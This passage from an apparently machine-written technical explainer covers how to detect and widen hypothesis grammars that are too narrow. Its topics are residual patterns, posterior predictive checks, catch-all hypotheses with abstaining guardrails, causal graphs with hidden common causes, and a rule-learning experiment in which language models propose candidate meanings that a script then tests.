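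Sousa and colleagues show how to report an exclusion clearly. Their table for Set A gives the Starobinsky model's score but leaves its rank blank, and explains that the search stopped at eight nodes, so readers won't mistake it for a model that scored badly and was dropped. Similarly, whenever the check finds no missing hypotheses, it could list well-known ones that the grammar excludes. This would take little work and would help most when a narrow grammar leaves out familiar hypotheses.

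But inspecting a grammar reveals a missing hypothesis only if somebody thinks to look for it, and nobody can list everything the rules leave out. A physicist will notice that sine is missing if the problem involves waves, but may not notice a missing function that nobody has yet used in that field. For hypotheses that nobody has thought of, a declared grammar is no easier to correct than an undeclared one.

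Inspection also works better for some gaps than for others. Operators, size limits and bans on loops are visible in the rules, but a poor variable can look ordinary. The name "total cholesterol" doesn't show that the number combines two substances with opposite effects, and the column heading "infections" doesn't show that the column counts positive tests. To find these gaps, the reviewers must include someone who knows how the measurements were made.

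## Detecting that a grammar is too narrow and widening it

Reviewers can find some of a grammar's gaps by reading its rules and others by comparing its hypotheses with data. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong in the same way, the grammar or its size limit probably excludes the true one. A program can test for this only if the missing hypothesis makes different predictions from the listed ones about data somebody has collected.

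### Signs that the whole list is wrong

One sign that a grammar is too narrow is a pattern in the *residuals*, the differences between the data and a formula's predictions. Suppose a supplier records monthly sales of heating oil, and the grammar has no sine or other repeating function. The best formula on the list may follow the long-term trend, but it will predict too little every winter and too much every summer. If only one formula leaves this pattern, that formula is poor, but if the hundred best all do, the list probably contains nothing better.

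Another sign is poor prediction of *held-out* data, which the program sets aside before fitting. The health authority needs predictions for a new hospital, so the program should hold out all the data from one hospital. Holding out random months from all 12 would only test whether a model can fill gaps in familiar records.

A *posterior predictive check* looks for one particular kind of misfit. Suppose a narrow template for infections contains only programs with Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. One hospital recorded an average of four infections a month over three years, with a variance of eight. The predictive check has five steps:

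1. Choose a statistic that the program might get wrong. Here it is the variance divided by the mean.
2. Fit the program to the record, draw parameter values from the posterior, and use them to generate an invented record of 36 months. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Calculate the statistic for every record. The invented values cluster around 1, and the real value is 2.
4. Find the share of invented records with a value at least as high as the real one. If there are four, this share, the *p-value*, is 0.0004.
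5. Multiply the p-value by the number of statistics tried, because one of many statistics can look unusual by chance. With 24 statistics the result is about 0.01, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This would show that one program is inadequate. To test the whole template, the checker repeats the steps for every program that scores above a loose threshold and determines whether they all fail. It doesn't have to correct further for the number of programs, because if one of them is true, that one should fail no more than about 5% of the time, however many false ones fail with it.

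The predictive check can be too lenient because it uses the same record to fit the program and to test it. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) describes a version that avoids this by comparing invented records with held-out data.

Choosing good statistics takes expertise. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose them and ordinary code calculate the p-values. In one test, radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on the floor where they were measured, but the fitted model used only uranium. The data also included two irrelevant columns, county and soil. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five were significant at the 1% level, and four of those correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. When a language model criticised the same fitted model without the statistical tests, the resulting revisions often added every available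 column.

In tests on synthetic data, CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. On real datasets, a language model used the criticisms to revise models written by experts. The revised models predicted held-out data better by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases, although this counts only the best of several revisions for each dataset. A checker should also use some statistics that people chose in advance, in case the generator and the critic miss the same problems.

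### A gap that observations cannot reveal

None of these tests would reveal the hidden coin that controls the two lamps, because X→Y and Y→X fit the observations as well as the true explanation does. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016), which adapts predictive checks to causal models, cautions that these checks can show where a model is wrong but can never prove it true.

Experiments can reveal the gap, because each of the three DAGs fails one of three tests:

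| Graph | Watching the lamps | Forcing X on | Forcing Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Y→X | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No arrow | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The observer needs both experiments. Suppose they force X on 20 times and Y comes on ten times. Under X→Y, a result that low has a probability of about 0.1%, so the estimator would reject that graph. It would then choose Y→X, which fits everything so far, and wrongly predict that forcing Y on will turn X on 82% of the time. Only the second experiment shows that no graph on the list is right.

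Outside knowledge can also reveal the gap, for instance if somebody has seen the coin. But a guardrail often has neither source of evidence, because it can't test a possibly harmful action by carrying it out, and perhaps nobody knows about the hidden cause.

### Reserving probability for a catch-all

A user in this position can still reserve some probability for "none of these", which philosophers call a *catch-all hypothesis*. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for a theory in particle physics. It uses experience in similar contexts to give a modest probability to explanations nobody has thought of. Imagined optimists and pessimists can disagree about its size.

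A catch-all hypothesis is hard to update when new data arrive because it isn't defined well enough to give them a probability. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, reprints an exchange in which the statistician George Barnard objected that hypotheses must meet this requirement. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10%. It rises to 92% if it makes the data 100 times as probable as the listed hypotheses do, and falls to 0.1% if it makes them a hundredth as probable, but nobody can calculate which is right.

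Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that a brilliant new one can be added when it appears. That makes the calculation possible by leaving the catch-all out of it. A user who still wants to allow for unknown hypotheses can calculate a range instead. If the catch-all has probability q and the listed hypotheses give an answer of A, the full answer lies between

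(1 − q) × A and (1 − q) × A + q.

With q = 10% and a 2% chance of harm under the listed hypotheses, the overall chance of harm is between 1.8% and 11.8%. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm cannot decide from this range, but it can *abstain*, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person. With a 10% reserve, however, the top of the range is at least 10% for every action, so this guardrail would never approve anything by itself. For it to approve any action, the reserve has to be smaller than the 5% tolerance, or somebody has to argue that the unknown hypotheses would not all predict harm.

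When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it can take its probability from the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can consider separately from the remaining unknown causes of a patient's symptoms. If two listed diseases have probabilities of 60% and 30% and the catch-all has 10%, the new disease might take 6% from the catch-all and leave it with 4%, without changing the other two.

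Widening a grammar can go wrong if people keep designing new hypotheses to fit old data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that one formal version of the method loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will approach the truth as data accumulate. An endless stream of false hypotheses, each fitted to past data, could keep displacing the true one. The paper fixes this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for explaining data that came before it. A checker that widens its grammar after a failed test should likewise collect fresh data before trusting any new hypothesis it finds.

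### A learner that abstains and asks for new rules

In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) tested abstention, widening and fresh data together. They invented a language for describing 32 scenes, which vary in shape, colour, motion and the number of objects. A speaker uses the language without mistakes, and a scripted learner has to work out what each word means.

The learner's grammar allows 32 meanings for a word: eight single properties, such as "red" or "even number", and 24 pairs, such as "red and fast". The learner deletes any meaning that conflicts with how the speaker uses the word. It then predicts whether the speaker will use the word in further scenes, and accepts a meaning only if those predictions are correct.

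Two words had meanings outside this grammar. One meant "more objects than in the previous scene", and the other meant "an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles". In all 30 runs, every listed meaning for these words eventually conflicted with the speaker's usage, so the list became empty and the learner abstained.

Cordella and Cappelli then let a language model propose up to five new rules whenever a list became empty. The rules had to be in a wider formal language that allowed two alternatives joined by "or" and comparisons between scenes. The script judged the proposals itself, discarding any that conflicted with the record and testing the rest on four fresh predictions.

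| Source of new rules | "More than before" solved | "Odd or even" solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 72% |
| Hand-extended list of 537 rules | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% |

In these runs, the learner accepted a meaning 54 times across the two models and was correct every time, although only about 11% of Haiku's usable proposals matched the record. With so few acceptances, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

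The enumeration in the last row did better than either language model, but people who already knew what was missing had extended the list. They had also designed the formal language for the proposals so that it could express both words. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can search a wider grammar without compromising the judge, not that it can invent a grammar. Changes to the prompt and to the code that read the model's answers also moved Sonnet's success on the first word from 30% to 0% and then to 90%.

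The learner also needs clear evidence to avoid accepting wrong meanings. In a separate test on six ordinary words, Cordella and Cappelli made the simulated speaker use or omit words by mistake. At an error rate of 2% per word, the learner accepted no wrong meanings in 50 runs. At 5% it accepted four, and at 10% it accepted five and left 79% of the words unresolved.

Another test used only scenes where a wrong meaning matched the right one. A learner that only watched and picked the simplest surviving meaning was wrong in all 50 runs. Under the same limit, the full learner reported both meanings as possible in nine runs and abstained in the other 41. The lamps pose the same problem. An empty list reliably signals a missing hypothesis only if that hypothesis eventually produces data that the listed ones cannot explain.

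### Ways to widen a grammar

The simplest change is to add an operator. Residuals can suggest which one, as the seasonal pattern in the heating oil residuals suggests a sine. But adding operators quickly lengthens the list of hypotheses. Adding sine to the grammar of Kronberger and colleagues raises the number of trees with up to ten nodes from 4.1 million to 15.7 million.

A checker can run several grammars and compare the results instead of building one large grammar. Sousa and colleagues did this with their two sets of operators for inflation. When they penalised complexity by counting symbols, both sets ranked the tower of exponentials first. When they used the prior trained on published models, Set A ranked θ₀ × (θ₁ + (log φ)²) first and Set B ranked θ₀ × φ^(θ₁/φ) first. Such a disagreement shows that the result depends on the grammar. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both sets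 contain exponentials and could have the same gap.

Causal graphs can be widened by allowing hidden common causes. A double-headed arrow, X↔Y, means that something outside the graph affects both variables. Graphs that combine double-headed and ordinary arrows, and have no loops, are called *acyclic directed mixed graphs*. Another option is to use only ordinary arrows but allow loops, which can represent feedback.

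| Variables | DAGs | With hidden common causes | With loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 200 | 64 |
| 4 | 543 | 34,752 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 29,281 | about 30 million | about 1 million |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | about 124 billion | about 1.1 billion |

At a million graphs a second, listing the mixed graphs on six variables would take about 34 hours, compared with four seconds for the DAGs.

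A program can also invent a variable, such as a coin that both lamps follow, and give it values. Many versions of that variable may fit the data equally well. A coin that both lamps follow 90% of the time produces the same observations as one that X always follows and Y follows 82% of the time. The difference is harmless here, because both versions predict that Y will be on half the time when someone forces X on. But the program can't identify what the invented variable is. A person or a language model has to suggest something measurable, such as voltage, and somebody then has to measure it. Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL also requires new measurements, because the total doesn't determine how much of each there is.

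### The lamps with hidden causes allowed

Allowing a hidden common cause gives six graphs for the two lamps: the original three, and the same three with a double-headed arrow added. Only the five graphs with at least one arrow can reproduce the observations.

The five graphs do not all imply the same probability that Y is on when X is forced on. The probability stays at 0.5 under Y→X, under X↔Y, and under the graph with both of those arrows. It is 0.82 under X→Y alone. The graph with both X→Y and X↔Y allows a range of probabilities.

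We can find the range by dividing the occasions into two equal groups, those when X would have come on anyway and those when it would have stayed off. In the first group, forcing X on changes nothing, so Y is on 82% of the time, which contributes 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. In the second group, nobody has seen what Y does when X is on. Y might never come on, which adds nothing, or always come on, which adds 0.5. The probability therefore lies between 0.41 and 0.91.

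The true answer, 0.50, is inside this range. Averaging the five graphs with equal weights would exclude it again, because the average lies between about 0.55 and 0.65. More observations would not improve the weights, since all five graphs fit equally well, so the estimator should report the range. Experiments are more useful in the wider grammar because it includes X↔Y. If forcing either lamp on leaves the other on half the time, X↔Y is the simplest graph that fits all the results.

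### What widening costs

The lamps are a small example of how a wider grammar leaves more questions open. A DAG chosen at random from the three belongs to a Markov equivalence class with 1.7 members on average. For a mixed graph chosen at random from the six, the average is 4.3.

Markov equivalence classes of DAGs stay small on average. Gillispie and Perlman found an average of fewer than four members for up to ten variables, counting each class once. The average is higher if you pick a graph at random and measure its class, because large classes contain more graphs. Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* that even this higher average stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are. They assume that every DAG is equally likely and that there are no loops or hidden common causes.

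There is no such limit when variables can have hidden common causes. Jahn and colleagues proved that the average for n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn²), where c is a positive constant. They assume that every mixed graph is equally likely, so each pair of variables has a 50% chance of a hidden common cause. If cn² were 10, the bound would be about a thousand graphs, and doubling the number of variables would raise it to about a trillion.

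The proof for hidden causes relies on arrows that the data cannot confirm or rule out. Suppose stress disturbs sleep, poor sleep leads to overeating, and night work, which the survey did not record, affects both sleep and overeating. If night work had no effect, comparing people who sleep equally badly would show whether stress also affects overeating directly. But because night work affects both, stress and overeating remain related in that comparison whether or not the direct arrow exists. A large random mixed graph contains many such arrows, and each one that can be present or absent independently of the others doubles the size of the class.

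These results describe growth and are not predictions for small graphs. The constant in the proof is 1/168, which for ten variables gives only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Real systems may also have fewer hidden causes than a random mixed graph.

Jahn and colleagues discuss a more compact language, *maximal ancestral graphs*, which always includes the arrows that cannot be determined from the data. Its classes may be smaller, but one graph can represent an enormous number of mixed graphs. If those mixed graphs lead to different conclusions about a treatment, the shorter list does not show the difference. Interventions can separate the graphs, but they note that nobody yet knows how to choose interventions efficiently when there are hidden causes or loops.

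How wide the grammar should be therefore depends on the decision. With three DAGs, the estimator gives a 66% chance of Y when X is forced on, which is precise and wrong. With six graphs, it gives a range of 41% to 91%, which is correct but too wide to show whether Y is more likely than not. That range is still enough to apply a rule that forbids any action with more than a 30% chance of turning Y on. A user can widen the grammar in stages and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the earlier answer depended on what the grammar excluded. Unless an experiment or outside knowledge can then settle the matter, the user has to choose between a short list of hypotheses that excludes many possibilities and a long one that leaves the decision open.
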